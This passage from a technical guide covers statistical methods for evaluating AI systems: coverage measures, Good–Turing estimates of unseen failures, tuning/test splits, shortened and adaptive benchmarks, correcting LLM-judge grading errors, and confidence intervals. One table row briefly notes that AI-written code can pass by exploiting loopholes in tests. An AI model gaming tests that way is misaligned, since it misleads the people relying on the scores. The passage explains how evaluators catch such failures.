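Testers can also list the conditions that might matter and test them in combination. If messages vary in language, topic, length and tone, with three settings for each, there are 81 combinations. A covering array is a smaller set of items that includes every combination of settings for any two conditions, or any three. In this example, nine items can cover every pair of settings, and 27 can cover every triple.

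*TestifAI* (2026) explains that the method assumes most failures require only a few conditions to occur together. The nine-item set may miss a failure that requires three particular settings at once, because it includes only nine of the 27 possible combinations of settings for any three conditions.

The percentage covered also depends on how the tester defines the conditions. *M³-Test* (2026), which tests systems that answer questions about images, gives the example of altering both the image and the text. Suppose there are four kinds of alteration for each, at three strengths. A tester who treats "image version" and "text version" as two conditions with 12 settings each needs 144 items to cover every pair of settings. A tester who treats kind and strength as separate conditions has four conditions, and can report the same 100% coverage of pairs with 16 items.

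Other measures are based on activity inside the system. Neuron coverage is the share of a neural network's internal units that the test inputs activate. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) describes DeepCT, a method that counts combinations of units, which can take a lot of computing for large models. *M³-Test* cites evidence that raising neuron coverage does not always help find defects, and therefore judges a set of tests by the failures it exposes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) argues that measures based on dividing up the possible inputs do not account for the statistical nature of AI systems.

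An assistant with a 20% chance of failing each of the nine items still has a 13% chance of passing them all. Full coverage means that every listed combination appeared at least once. It cannot prove that the system handles each combination reliably, or that the list included every condition that matters. It also gives no failure rate, because a combination that customers use daily counts the same as one they never use.

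### Failure types that have not appeared yet

Suppose testers read 1,000 randomly chosen outputs, sort the failures into types and find that 12 types occurred exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate uses these single sightings to calculate how often something new would turn up:

chance that the next output shows a new type ≈ types seen exactly once / outputs = 12 / 1,000 = 1.2%

*Confidence Intervals Using Turing's Estimator* (2025) reports that I. J. Good published the method in 1953 and gave most of the credit to Alan Turing, who had developed it while working on the Enigma code. Turing's justification is lost, but a short one follows from an identity in *Forking* (2026). If a failure type occurs with probability p, the chance that it is missing from n outputs and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that it appears exactly once in n + 1 outputs is (n + 1) × p(1 − p)ⁿ, because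 the single appearance could be in any position. Adding these up over all types shows that the chance of seeing a new type in the next output equals the expected number of types that appear exactly once in n + 1 outputs, divided by n + 1. With 1,000 outputs, using n instead of n + 1 makes almost no difference.

The 1.2% is a rough figure, since a second sample could easily contain 8 or 16 single sightings. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) quotes a general guarantee, but with 1,000 outputs and 95% confidence it allows an error of more than six percentage points, which is too large to be useful here. The estimate also doesn't show how many types of fault remain or how harmful they are. It might reflect a few uncommon faults or hundreds of extremely rare ones.

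An extension predicts how many new types further testing would reveal. The original version predicts the result of doubling the sample by adding the number of types seen once, subtracting the number seen twice, adding the number seen three times, and so on. With counts of 12, 5 and 2, it predicts about nine new types in the next 1,000 outputs. *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities* (2025) uses a smoothed version, which is more stable, to estimate how much knowledge a language model has that has not yet appeared in its outputs.

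The answer depends on how finely testers divide the types. In *Blind-Spot Mass*, Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026) applied related reasoning to data from wearable motion sensors. They sorted the data into 14 activities, then added the sensor's tilt and the intensity of movement, which gave 44 and then 78 categories. The share of use that fell into categories with too few examples rose each time, although the data had not changed. A standard that uses Good–Turing should therefore fix the list of types, or the rule for creating new ones, before anyone reads the outputs.

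Repeated or related outputs can also make the estimate badly wrong. If testers run each item three times and a fault appears every time, they will count it three times instead of recording it as a single sighting. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) analyses the extreme case of a sequence in which every symbol drawn appears at least twice in a row before the next draw. If each one appears two or three times and there are far more possible symbols than observations, the chance that the next symbol is new is about 40%, but the Good–Turing estimate is close to zero. Testers can avoid the simplest form of this problem by counting only one output per item.

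### Items used for tuning

Before the final run, testers often adjust the wording of the prompt, the output format or how much reasoning the model may do. If they keep the version with the best score and report that score, it will usually be too high, because chance probably helped that version come out on top. Suppose a tester tries 20 prompts on the same 200 items, and each prompt has a true accuracy of 80%. If their results were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 85% on average. The effect is smaller when different prompts succeed on the same items, as they tend to, but testers can remove it only by scoring the chosen version on new items.

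Using the same items for tuning and for final results is one of the most common and consequential mistakes in this work, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network recommends dividing the items into three separate sets: two to five items for exploring by hand, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. Evaluators should not look at the final set while tuning.

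For a benchmark of 200 items, this leaves 40 to 60 for the final test. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error is about 12 points with 40 items, 11 with 50 and 10 with 60, compared with 5.5 if all 200 were used. A system that scores 80% on the final test could therefore have a true accuracy anywhere from roughly 70% to 90%, a range too wide to show whether it meets most pass marks.

A footnote in the guidance describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the exploratory or tuning set is typically what matters. For anyone relying on the reported score, the absolute size of the final set matters more. A margin of five points requires 246 items in the final set, so if that set is 20–30% of the benchmark, the whole benchmark needs 820 to 1,230 items. A better rule for a standard would be to set aside enough items for the required margin first, then tune on the rest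 or on items from another source. If nobody tunes anything, the whole benchmark can serve as the final test.

Small benchmarks have too few items to split comfortably between tuning and testing. Keeping 140 of the 200 items for the final test reduces the margin of error to 6.6 points, but leaves only 60 for telling good prompts from bad ones. An alternative is to tune on four fifths of the items, score the remaining fifth, and repeat until every fifth has been scored. All 200 items then contribute to the score, but it measures the tuning procedure rather than one finished system, because each round may have chosen a different prompt.

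The tester should divide the items at random between tuning and final testing but keep related items in the same set, since two questions about the same medicine leaflet are not really separate. If the tester adjusts the prompt after a disappointing final result, the items used for that result become tuning items, and the next final score needs new ones.

### Shortened benchmarks

Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so researchers have looked for smaller sets of items that give almost the same score. Ling, Lin and colleagues (2026) reviewed 119 papers on the subject in *Are We Testing Too Much?*. On some well-known benchmarks, fewer than 20% of the items gave a score close to the full result, but they found no single percentage that was reliable for every benchmark.

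Many methods use results from earlier models to choose the items or to predict the score on the items left out. In *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark*, Zhang, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks. In one experiment, the earlier and new models came from the same pool. In the other, the earlier models were the weakest half and the new ones were the top 30%, which is closer to what happens when a developer releases a better model. The table gives the average error in estimating the full-benchmark score, in percentage points.

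| Method | Similar models, 50 items | Similar models, 200 items | Stronger models, 50 items | Stronger models, 200 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over a random sample | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random sample, with a regression fitted to earlier models | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Selected items, with a statistical model of difficulty (GP-IRT) | 3.3 | 1.4 | 4.7 | 2.5 |
| Random sample, with corrected predictions (AIPW) | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

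With 50 items, the regression nearly halves the error for familiar kinds of model but almost triples it for stronger ones. Extra items barely help with the stronger models, because the error comes from a relationship that no longer holds for them. Only the last method did better on average than a plain random sample in both experiments. It predicts the new model's result on every item and uses the predictions only to correct for an unusually easy or hard sample. Suppose a model gets 80% on 50 items out of 1,000, and the predictions average 82% on those 50 but 78% on the rest. The sample looks four points easier than the rest, so the method lowers the estimate to 76.2%. If the predictions are useless, the result is about as good as the plain average.

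Even random samples are occasionally far off. Ling, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Almost Enough?*, measured the errors on 70 benchmarks. With a random 10% of the items, scores differed from the full benchmark score by an average of 3.2 points for text benchmarks and 5.5 for agent benchmarks. With 2%, the differences were 7.4 and 13.3. Most samples had smaller errors than these averages, but a few had much larger ones. The same items tend to be hard for different models, so an easy sample raises all their scores, and testing more models does not average the error away. This matters more for a pass mark than for a ranking, because a shared error can lift every model over the pass mark while leaving their order much the same. The paper's method, BestRand, draws many random samples and uses a few cheap models to pick the most typical one. With 10% of the items, it reduced the average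 errors to 2.7 and 4.8 points.

### Adaptive tests

An adaptive test chooses each item according to the answers so far, as some school and university exams do. It relies on item response theory, which resembles the mixed model in the previous section but gives each item two properties. Difficulty is the level of ability at which a model has a 50% chance of success, and discrimination is how sharply that chance rises with ability. The test picks the item with the most information about the current estimate of the model's ability:

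information = discrimination² × p(1 − p)

Here p is the model's estimated chance of success on the item. The formula favours items that the model has about an even chance of getting right, so weak and strong models may both answer about half correctly. The tester therefore cannot report the share correct as a score, and has to convert the answers into an estimate of ability.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used 102 existing models to estimate the properties of items in six benchmarks and then tested six other models at many stages of their training. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, their adaptive method used a fiftieth of the items, yet it predicted results on a related benchmark better than random sampling did, and its scores fluctuated less between stages.

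Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks and 192 models. On three of the benchmarks, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random ones. With 25 items the advantage shrank to 4–21%, and with 50, random items did as well or better on five of the eight benchmarks. The researchers checked the method on models drawn at random from the same group as the rest, so these figures correspond to the easier of Zhang and colleagues' two experiments. They also note that reproducing a benchmark's score with a short test does not show that the benchmark predicts safety in deployment.

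Adaptive testing gives each model a different set of items, which makes results harder to compare and repeat. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) describes an alternative that uses one short set for all models, with some loss of accuracy for individual models. A developer could use either kind of test for daily checks. For a certificate, a random sample is safer, especially if the system is stronger than the models used to design the short test.

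These errors are differences from the full benchmark's score, so they add to the uncertainty in using that score to estimate performance on the wider population. Some short benchmarks keep only the difficult or most revealing items and report the score on those directly, without trying to reproduce the full score. The survey by Ling and colleagues treats these as a separate case from compression. A system that scores 90% on the original might score 60% on such a set, so a pass mark written for one would be meaningless for the other.

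## Scoring outputs when the grader makes mistakes

A test score counts the outputs the grader accepted, including any it should have rejected, and leaves out any it rejected by mistake. Consistent mistakes do not average out as the sample grows, so the tester has to measure them and correct the score.

### How graders fail

| Grader | How it decides | Typical mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | A program compares the output with a stored answer | Rejects correct answers in another form; repeats any error in the key |
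| Program | It runs the output, for example by putting code through a set of tests | Accepts faulty work that the tests do not cover or that exploits a loophole in them |
| Person | Someone reads the output and applies written rules | Gets tired, overlooks subtle errors, disagrees with other people |
| Language model | It reads the output and the marking instructions, then gives a verdict | Favours long or well-presented answers |

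Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, describe a marking error on PHYBench, a set of physics problems with an answer key. A model gave the tension in a rope as P/(3√6), and the key had √6P/18. The two expressions are equal, but the marking program gave the answer no credit.

A language model used as a grader can usually handle differences in notation, but features unrelated to correctness can affect its judgments. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured 12 such biases, including preferences for longer answers and for answers in a particular position, and still found them in strong models. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026), three recent models compared pairs of answers and chose the worse one up to 50.5% of the time when it had the more impressive citations. Firmer instructions to ignore citations reduced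 this to zero, but some of them also made the models declare ties between answers that people had confirmed were moderately different in quality.

Asking the grader how sure it is does not solve the problem. In *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on 350 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one subtly wrong one. GPT-4o was right about 50% of the time, and its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by an average of 39 percentage points. The most accurate model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, was right 77% of the time, with a gap of 12 points. Newer models may do better, but testers can find out only by comparing the models' verdicts with reliable ones.

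### From the raw score to the true accuracy

Suppose the shop uses a language model to grade 1,000 answers, of which 800 are correct. The grader accepts 90% of correct answers, which is its sensitivity, and rejects 70% of incorrect ones, which is its specificity. It therefore accepts 720 of the 800 correct answers and 60 of the 200 incorrect ones, giving a raw score of 78%, although the true accuracy is 80%. In general:

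expected raw score = (true accuracy × sensitivity) + (1 − true accuracy) × (1 − specificity)

The raw score is close to the true accuracy here only because the 80 wrongly rejected answers nearly cancel out the 60 wrongly accepted ones. If an assistant got only 167 of 1,000 answers right, the same grader would accept 150 of the correct answers and 250 of the 833 incorrect ones. The raw score would be 40%, more than twice the true accuracy of 17%.

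A tester who knows the sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for the true accuracy:

true accuracy = (raw score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the two raw scores in the example, this gives:

(0.78 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.48 / 0.60 = 0.80

(0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.10 / 0.60 = 0.17

This is the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. The denominator is the grader's acceptance rate for correct answers (90%) minus its acceptance rate for incorrect ones (30%), which is 0.6. Two assistants whose true accuracy differs by ten points will therefore differ by only six points in raw score. If the two rates were equal, the denominator would be zero and no correction could recover the accuracy.

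With this grader, raw scores are right on average only when the true accuracy is 75%. They are too high when the true accuracy is below 75% and too low when it is above.

### Estimating the grader's error rates

In practice, the tester has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a set of outputs that both people and the grader have marked. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty from this step. It is based on the following variance:

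variance ≈ [ s(1 − s)/n + (1 − a)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + a² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁ ] / (Se + Sp − 1)²

Here s is the raw score on n test outputs, a is the corrected accuracy, and Se and Sp are the grader's sensitivity and specificity. The calibration set contains m₀ incorrect outputs and m₁ correct ones. The term with n shrinks as the tester grades more outputs automatically, but the other two shrink only with more human labels.

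The table applies their method, with its small-sample adjustments, to 1,000 test outputs and a calibration set of 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs.

| Raw score | Interval that ignores grader error | Corrected accuracy | Interval with both sources of uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 78% | 75% to 81% | 80% | 71% to 91% |
| 40% | 37% to 43% | 17% | 1% to 29% |

In simulations with the same grader and 200 labels, the corrected intervals contained the true accuracy about 95% of the time at every level of accuracy. Intervals around the raw score almost never contained it, except near the accuracy level where the grader's two kinds of error cancel out.

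Lee and colleagues also suggest how to divide the human labels. When most answers are correct, labels on correct answers are more useful, because sensitivity affects more of the score. Under their rule, a tester with 200 labels would use 134 on correct answers and 66 on incorrect ones if the raw score were 78%, and 56 on correct answers and 144 on incorrect ones if it were 40%. Compared with an equal split, this shortens the interval by about 6% in the first case and 13% in the second. The tester does not know which answers are correct until somebody has marked them, so reaching the chosen split may require extra marking.

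In the paper's example, about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than ten points wide. However, its published formula gives a width of 13 points for 200 labels split equally, and getting below ten takes about 360. The example's raw score is 30%, which for this grader means a true accuracy of zero, so the interval can extend only upward. At a raw score of 78%, an equal split would need nearly 600 labels to get below ten points, even with unlimited automatic grading.

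Lee and colleagues used 10% of the human votes in a Chatbot Arena dataset for calibration and estimated how often each of six older models won against the others. The corrected 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95–99% of trials, but they were 18 to 27 points wide. With Gemini-3-Flash as grader, raw scores never ranked the six models in the same order as the human votes, while corrected scores did in 37% of trials. With GPT-4.1, correction reduced the share of trials with the correct order from 86% to 46%, because the raw scores were already nearly in the right order and the small calibration set added more noise than the correction removed. When the calibration set grew to 40% of the votes, correction helped again, giving the correct order in 75% of trials, compared with 61% for raw scores.

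### Prediction-powered inference

If people have to mark 200 answers to calibrate a grader, the shop could simply report the score from those 200. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from that human score and uses the automatic verdicts to adjust it:

estimate = human score on labelled sample + λ × (raw score on the rest − raw score on labelled sample)

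Suppose people accept 79% of the 200 labelled answers and the grader accepts 76% of them. The grader accepts 78% of the thousands of other answers, so the labelled answers were apparently a little harder than the rest, and the human score should be raised. The original method sets λ to 1, which adds the full 2-point difference and gives 81%. A later version, PPI++, chooses the λ with the smallest variance, which is about 0.56 for this grader and gives 80.1%. The corrected predictions for shortened benchmarks in the previous section use the same idea.

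The next table gives the 95% margin of error, in percentage points, when people label 200 randomly chosen answers, the true accuracy is 80%, and the automatic grader scores a very large number of answers.

| Method | Sensitivity 90%, specificity 70% | Sensitivity and specificity both 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Human score on the 200 answers alone | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 7.8 | 3.4 |
| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.2 | 3.1 |
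| PPI++ | 4.5 | 2.9 |

With the weaker grader, the Rogan–Gladen correction is less precise than human marking alone. Lee and colleagues found the same on Chatbot Arena, where none of the seven graders they tested was accurate enough to make the correction more precise. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both have to exceed about 85% before the correction can be more precise than human marking at any level of accuracy.

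PPI++ avoids this problem because it can reduce λ towards zero when the verdicts are uninformative. In the table, it makes 200 labels worth about 300 with the weaker grader and about 750 with the better one. However, *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result that correction methods can at most halve the number of human labels needed when the grader is only as accurate as the model it grades.

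Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that prediction-powered inference has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples, unless the grader is perfect. The proof assumes that the labelled and unlabelled outputs come from the same population. They compared the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 41 to 49 human labels for each pair. The average width of the 90% intervals was 27 to 30 points for PPI++ and 76 to 96 points for Rogan–Gladen, which makes the Rogan–Gladen intervals almost uninformative.

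### When the labelled outputs are different

Suppose the shop kept 200 labelled answers from an old assistant that was right half the time. The grader accepted 60% of them, overstating the accuracy by ten points. If the shop subtracts ten points from the new assistant's raw score of 78%, as prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would, it gets 68% instead of the true 80%. The Rogan–Gladen correction still gives 80%, because it uses the grader's separate error rates for correct and incorrect answers, which have not changed.

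Lee and colleagues confirmed this in simulations, and *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) found the same when it compared Rogan–Gladen estimates with those from its own method. When the share of correct answers in the calibration set differed from the share in the test, the Rogan–Gladen estimates stayed within about 0.7 points of the truth on average, while the paper's own estimates were off by up to 14 points. When the two shares matched, the paper's method needed fewer labels.

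The Rogan–Gladen correction still assumes that the grader has the same error rates on both systems' answers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example where this assumption fails. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma. Its acceptance rates for correct and incorrect answers differed by 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen. A Rogan–Gladen correction with shared error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with an interval of 19 to 49 points behind. PPI++, with separate labels for each model, correctly put Gemma ahead, by 15 points, but its interval of 6 to 24 points still excluded the true difference.

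On mathematics questions, the two models were almost equally accurate, and the data did not clearly show that the grader treated them differently. Yet applying the same correction to both models put Gemma nine points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. A standard should therefore require separate labels for each system in a close comparison.

For a single score, PPI++ is better if people can label a random sample of the outputs under test. The Rogan–Gladen correction suits a calibration set whose share of correct answers differs from that of the outputs under test, such as a set that deliberately includes many mistakes. To use it, the tester needs evidence that the grader's error rates also apply to those outputs. If the grader is poor, or there are only a few hundred outputs in total, people may as well mark the outputs directly.

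### Why rare failures are hardest

Suppose 0.1% of the shop's answers are dangerous, and the grader wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. In 100,000 answers, there are 100 dangerous ones and 99,900 safe ones. Even if the grader catches every dangerous answer, it flags 1,099 answers, which gives a raw failure rate of 1.1%, about 11 times the true rate. Of those flags, 999 (91%) are false.

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) gives the Rogan–Gladen correction in a form that suits failures:

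failure rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

The catch rate is the share of failures that the grader flags. Subtracting the false-flag rate from the 1.1% of answers flagged leaves a small number, so a small error in the false-flag rate can change the estimate a lot. If the shop put the false-flag rate at 0.9%, it would estimate that 0.2% of answers were dangerous, but at 1.1% it would estimate about zero. Measuring a false-flag rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 38,000 answers that people have checked and found safe.

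Having people check all 1,099 flags takes much less work. This removes the false flags but does not reveal the failures the grader missed. If the grader missed half of the failures, the other 98,951 answers would contain 50, and a random check of 1,000 would find at least one only about 40% of the time. The tester can estimate the share of failures the grader catches by planting known failures among the outputs, as long as they resemble the real ones.

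The upper confidence limit on the failure rate also needs correcting for missed failures when the grader flags no outputs. If the grader misses half of all failures, the rate of flagged failures is half the true rate, so the limit doubles, for example from 0.1% with a perfect grader to 0.2%. The catch rate is also uncertain. If the grader caught 10 of 20 planted failures, its true catch rate could be as low as 30%, which would more than triple the limit.

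### When people disagree or the answer key is wrong

All these corrections assume the human labels are correct. Suppose a grader is perfect, but its human checkers mislabel 5% of answers at random. If 80% of answers are correct, the checkers will mark 77% of all answers as correct. The grader will appear to reject only 83% of incorrect answers, because the other 17% of the answers marked incorrect were actually correct. A Rogan–Gladen correction with these figures would change the grader's accurate score of 80% to 77%, reproducing the checkers' mistakes.

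Graders can disagree without either being mistaken. Two people may both understand an answer about refunds but differ over whether it is polite enough. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree or have a fixed way of settling their differences. A standard has to specify how to settle them. It could use the majority of three trained raters or the ruling of a senior member of staff, but these rules define different target quantities and may give different scores.

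The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests calculating the agreement between graders. The percentage of answers on which they agree can be misleading when most answers are acceptable, because two graders who each accept 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. If two graders each accepted 90% of answers and agreed on 91%, kappa would be (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

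An answer key can also contain errors, which matter more as systems improve. Suppose 4% of the answers in a key are wrong. If a system gets 60% of the questions right, only about 6% of the answers marked wrong are actually correct. If it gets 98% right, the figure is about 66%, and its measured score will be around 94%.

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics. Physicists wrote the problems and supplied the solutions. The agents had to give final answers as numbers, so no language model had to judge whether two formulas were equivalent. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50. Chandra and colleagues first marked several of these correct answers as wrong, but when the experts looked again, they found subtle errors in their own solutions. A later check also found two questions that left a convention open, so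 the answer key now accepts each of the conventions the agents used.

Ansari and colleagues looked for such errors in six physics benchmarks. Of the 308 errors they counted, 194 came from a faulty question or reference answer, 95 from the grader and only 19 from the model. On CMT-Benchmark, experts corrected the question or answer in 29 of the 50 problems and dropped one. After these changes, GPT-5.6-Sol's score rose from 61% to 87% with the same grader.

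The evidence is weaker for the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, where the same model's score rose from 47% to 79%. The experts reviewed only questions that the model had failed on every attempt in an earlier run, and they removed 86 faulty ones, leaving 116 of the original 202. The average number of accepted answers fell from about 96 to about 91, so the score rose because it was divided by fewer questions. If the experts had repaired the 86 questions instead, the score could have been anywhere from 45% to 88%. They also could not find incorrect answers that the grader had accepted, because they reviewed only failed questions. To avoid both problems, a tester should check random samples of accepted and rejected answers, and rescore every system after changing the key.

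### How to validate a grader

A standard could require the following steps before anyone relies on a grader's scores:

1. Write down what makes an output acceptable, with examples of borderline cases, and say whose judgement settles disputes.
2. Fix the grader, including the model version and the marking instructions. Use separate outputs for improving the instructions and for validation.
3. Draw a random sample of the outputs that the grader will mark, from every system in the comparison. If incorrect outputs are rare, add more of those that the grader rejected, and weight the results to correct for this.
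4. Have at least two people label each output independently, without seeing the grader's verdict or the name of the system. Record how often they agree before they discuss their differences.
5. Calculate sensitivity and specificity with confidence intervals, for each system and each important type of request. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of about 6 points and a specificity of 70% a margin of about 9.
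6. Change things that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, their length or the style of their citations, and count how often the verdict changes.
7. Choose the correction method before seeing the final scores, and report the raw score beside the corrected one.

The tester should repeat the validation after changing the grader. The tester should also collect new labels for a new version of the assistant, because the grader may detect a larger or smaller share of that version's mistakes.

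### Outputs that nobody can reliably grade

Sometimes even experts cannot tell whether an output is right, such as a ten-year business plan or a long analysis of a legal dispute that no court has decided. A language model can still mark such an output, but there are no reliable labels to check the mark against.

The tester may be able to change the task. For example, experts can check the factual claims in a business plan, and a forecast can be scored once the outcome is known. These tests support narrower claims, since a plan with accurate facts can still be a bad plan. The International Network warns that automatic grading can push evaluators towards whatever is easy for machines to score. The tester could also measure the share of outputs that a named panel of experts approves, but the result would be a claim about the panel's opinion.

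If some outputs are impossible to grade, the tester can report a range. Suppose experts accept 820 of 1,000 answers, reject 100 and cannot decide about 80. The share of correct answers in the sample is between 82% and 90%, before adding the margin of error for sampling. Leaving out the undecided answers would give 89%, but this assumes they are about as good as the rest, and hard-to-judge answers may well be worse. With a pass mark of 85%, the test would be inconclusive until someone found a way to grade more of the 80.

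## Calculating the margin of error

After grading, the tester can use one of several formulas to turn the number of correct answers, such as 49 out of 50, into a range for the system's accuracy. The formulas give nearly the same range for thousands of independent items, but with 50 items and a score close to 100%, the choice of formula can determine whether a system appears to meet a requirement. All of them give too narrow a range when the items are related, so related items need a separate correction.

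### Four intervals for 49 correct out of 50

The simplest formula is the normal approximation:

score ± 1.96 × √(score × (1 − score) / n)

The usual formula for the margin of error relies on the central limit theorem, a result in statistics that the average of many independent values roughly follows a bell curve. For 49 correct answers out of 50, the standard error is 2.0 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from 94.1% to 101.9%, although accuracy cannot exceed 100%. For 50 correct out of 50, the interval runs from 100% to 100%, although 50 correct answers cannot prove that a system never fails.

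These problems arise because the formula calculates the scatter as if the true accuracy were equal to the score. Scores have little scatter when the true accuracy is near 100%, but a system that is 90% accurate has more, and it will occasionally get 49 out of 50. The Wilson interval takes this into account. It contains every true accuracy for which the observed score is within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that belongs to that accuracy. Solving for the two ends gives:

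(s + z²/2n ± z × √(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here s is the score, n is the number of items and z is 1.96. A score of 49 out of 50 gives a range of 89.5% to 99.6%. As a check on the lower limit, the standard error at a true accuracy of 89.5% is about 4.3 points, and the score of 98% is 1.96 standard errors above 89.5%.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact probabilities instead of a bell curve. Its lower limit, 89.4%, is the accuracy at which a system has a 2.5% chance of getting 49 or more right. Its upper limit, 99.9%, is the accuracy at which a system has a 2.5% chance of getting 49 or fewer right.

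A Bayesian interval starts from a prior, a description of how plausible each accuracy was before the test. If every accuracy from 0% to 100% was equally plausible, the plausibilities after the test follow a beta distribution whose parameters are the number of correct answers plus 1 and the number of incorrect answers plus 1. The middle 95% of that distribution runs from 89.6% to 99.5%. A tester who accepts the prior can say that the true accuracy has a 95% chance of being in this range, which the other three methods do not allow.

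The table's last column shows each method's coverage. This is how often the method's interval would contain the true accuracy if testers repeatedly gave 50 items to a system that is 98% accurate.

| Method | 95% interval for 49 out of 50 | Coverage at a true accuracy of 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 94.1% to 101.9% | 64% |
| Wilson | 89.5% to 99.6% | 92% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 89.4% to 99.9% | 98% |
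| Bayesian, all accuracies equally plausible | 89.6% to 99.5% | 92% |

The normal approximation works poorly for a system with 98% accuracy when only 50 items are checked, mainly because the system gets all 50 right 36% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to a single point. Wilson and Bayesian 95% intervals have coverage close to 95% on average, but their coverage can be lower at particular accuracies. The Clopper–Pearson interval always has at least 95% coverage, but it is somewhat wider.

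*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) considers the Wilson and Clopper–Pearson methods reasonable. It finds the normal approximation among the worst methods, although it is one of the two most common in practice. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) compared methods on simulated and real evaluation data. For right-or-wrong results, the Wilson interval and the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian method, had the best combination of coverage and width.

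A standard could make Wilson the default and require Clopper–Pearson where wrongly passing a system would have serious consequences. It could also allow Bayesian intervals if it fixes the prior, since a supplier free to choose the prior could pick one that assumes the system is good. The choice of method matters less for larger samples with scores further from 100%. For example, with 180 correct out of 200, the normal approximation gives 85.8% to 94.2% and Wilson gives 85.1% to 93.4%.

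### Miller's error bars and the objection to them

In 2024, most published scores on question-and-answer benchmarks had no confidence interval. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to calculate one using the normal approximation. It also recommends correcting for related questions, comparing systems question by question, and calculating in advance how many questions a comparison needs.

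Miller also checked the intervals in Meta's report on its Llama 3 models. They were probably too narrow for reading tests, where several questions share a passage, and too wide for tests that give partial credit. Using score × (1 − score) is correct only if every answer earns either 0 or 1. If every answer earned exactly 0.8, the results would not vary, but the formula would treat them as if 80% of them were right and 20% wrong. For partial credit, the tester should divide the standard deviation of the actual marks by √n.

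In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) objected to using the central limit theorem on tests with fewer than a few hundred items. They simulated systems whose true accuracy could be anything from 0% to 100%, gave them tests of 3, 10, 30 or 100 items, and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true accuracy. With 100 items, the 95% intervals from the normal approximation contained it only 92.5% of the time, and the shortfall was larger on smaller tests. Wilson and Bayesian intervals contained it close to 95% of the time at every test size.

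The shortfall of 2.5 points is an average over all accuracies. For a system with a true accuracy of 98%, coverage with 100 items is only about 87%, and many new benchmarks have fewer than 100 items. In results from a tool-use test with 20 questions, Bowyer and colleagues found that the normal approximation gave intervals that extended beyond 0% or 100%, or had no width.

The simulations favoured the Bayesian method because its prior matched how the accuracies were generated. When Bowyer and colleagues changed the spread of accuracies, the Bayesian intervals were too wide on small tests but generally still performed at least as well as the normal approximation. They accept that the central limit theorem works for tests with thousands of items, so they and Miller disagree mainly about small tests. Since the Wilson interval is just as easy to calculate and does no worse on large tests, a standard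 has little reason to allow the normal approximation for a single right-or-wrong score.

### Related items and the effective sample size

These formulas treat every item as a separate piece of information. But benchmarks often contain related items, such as ten questions about one passage, the same puzzle with different numbers, or the same question in several languages. If the pharmacy's assistant misreads a medicine leaflet, it may get every question about that leaflet wrong.

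The design effect shows how much this increases the variance of the score:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

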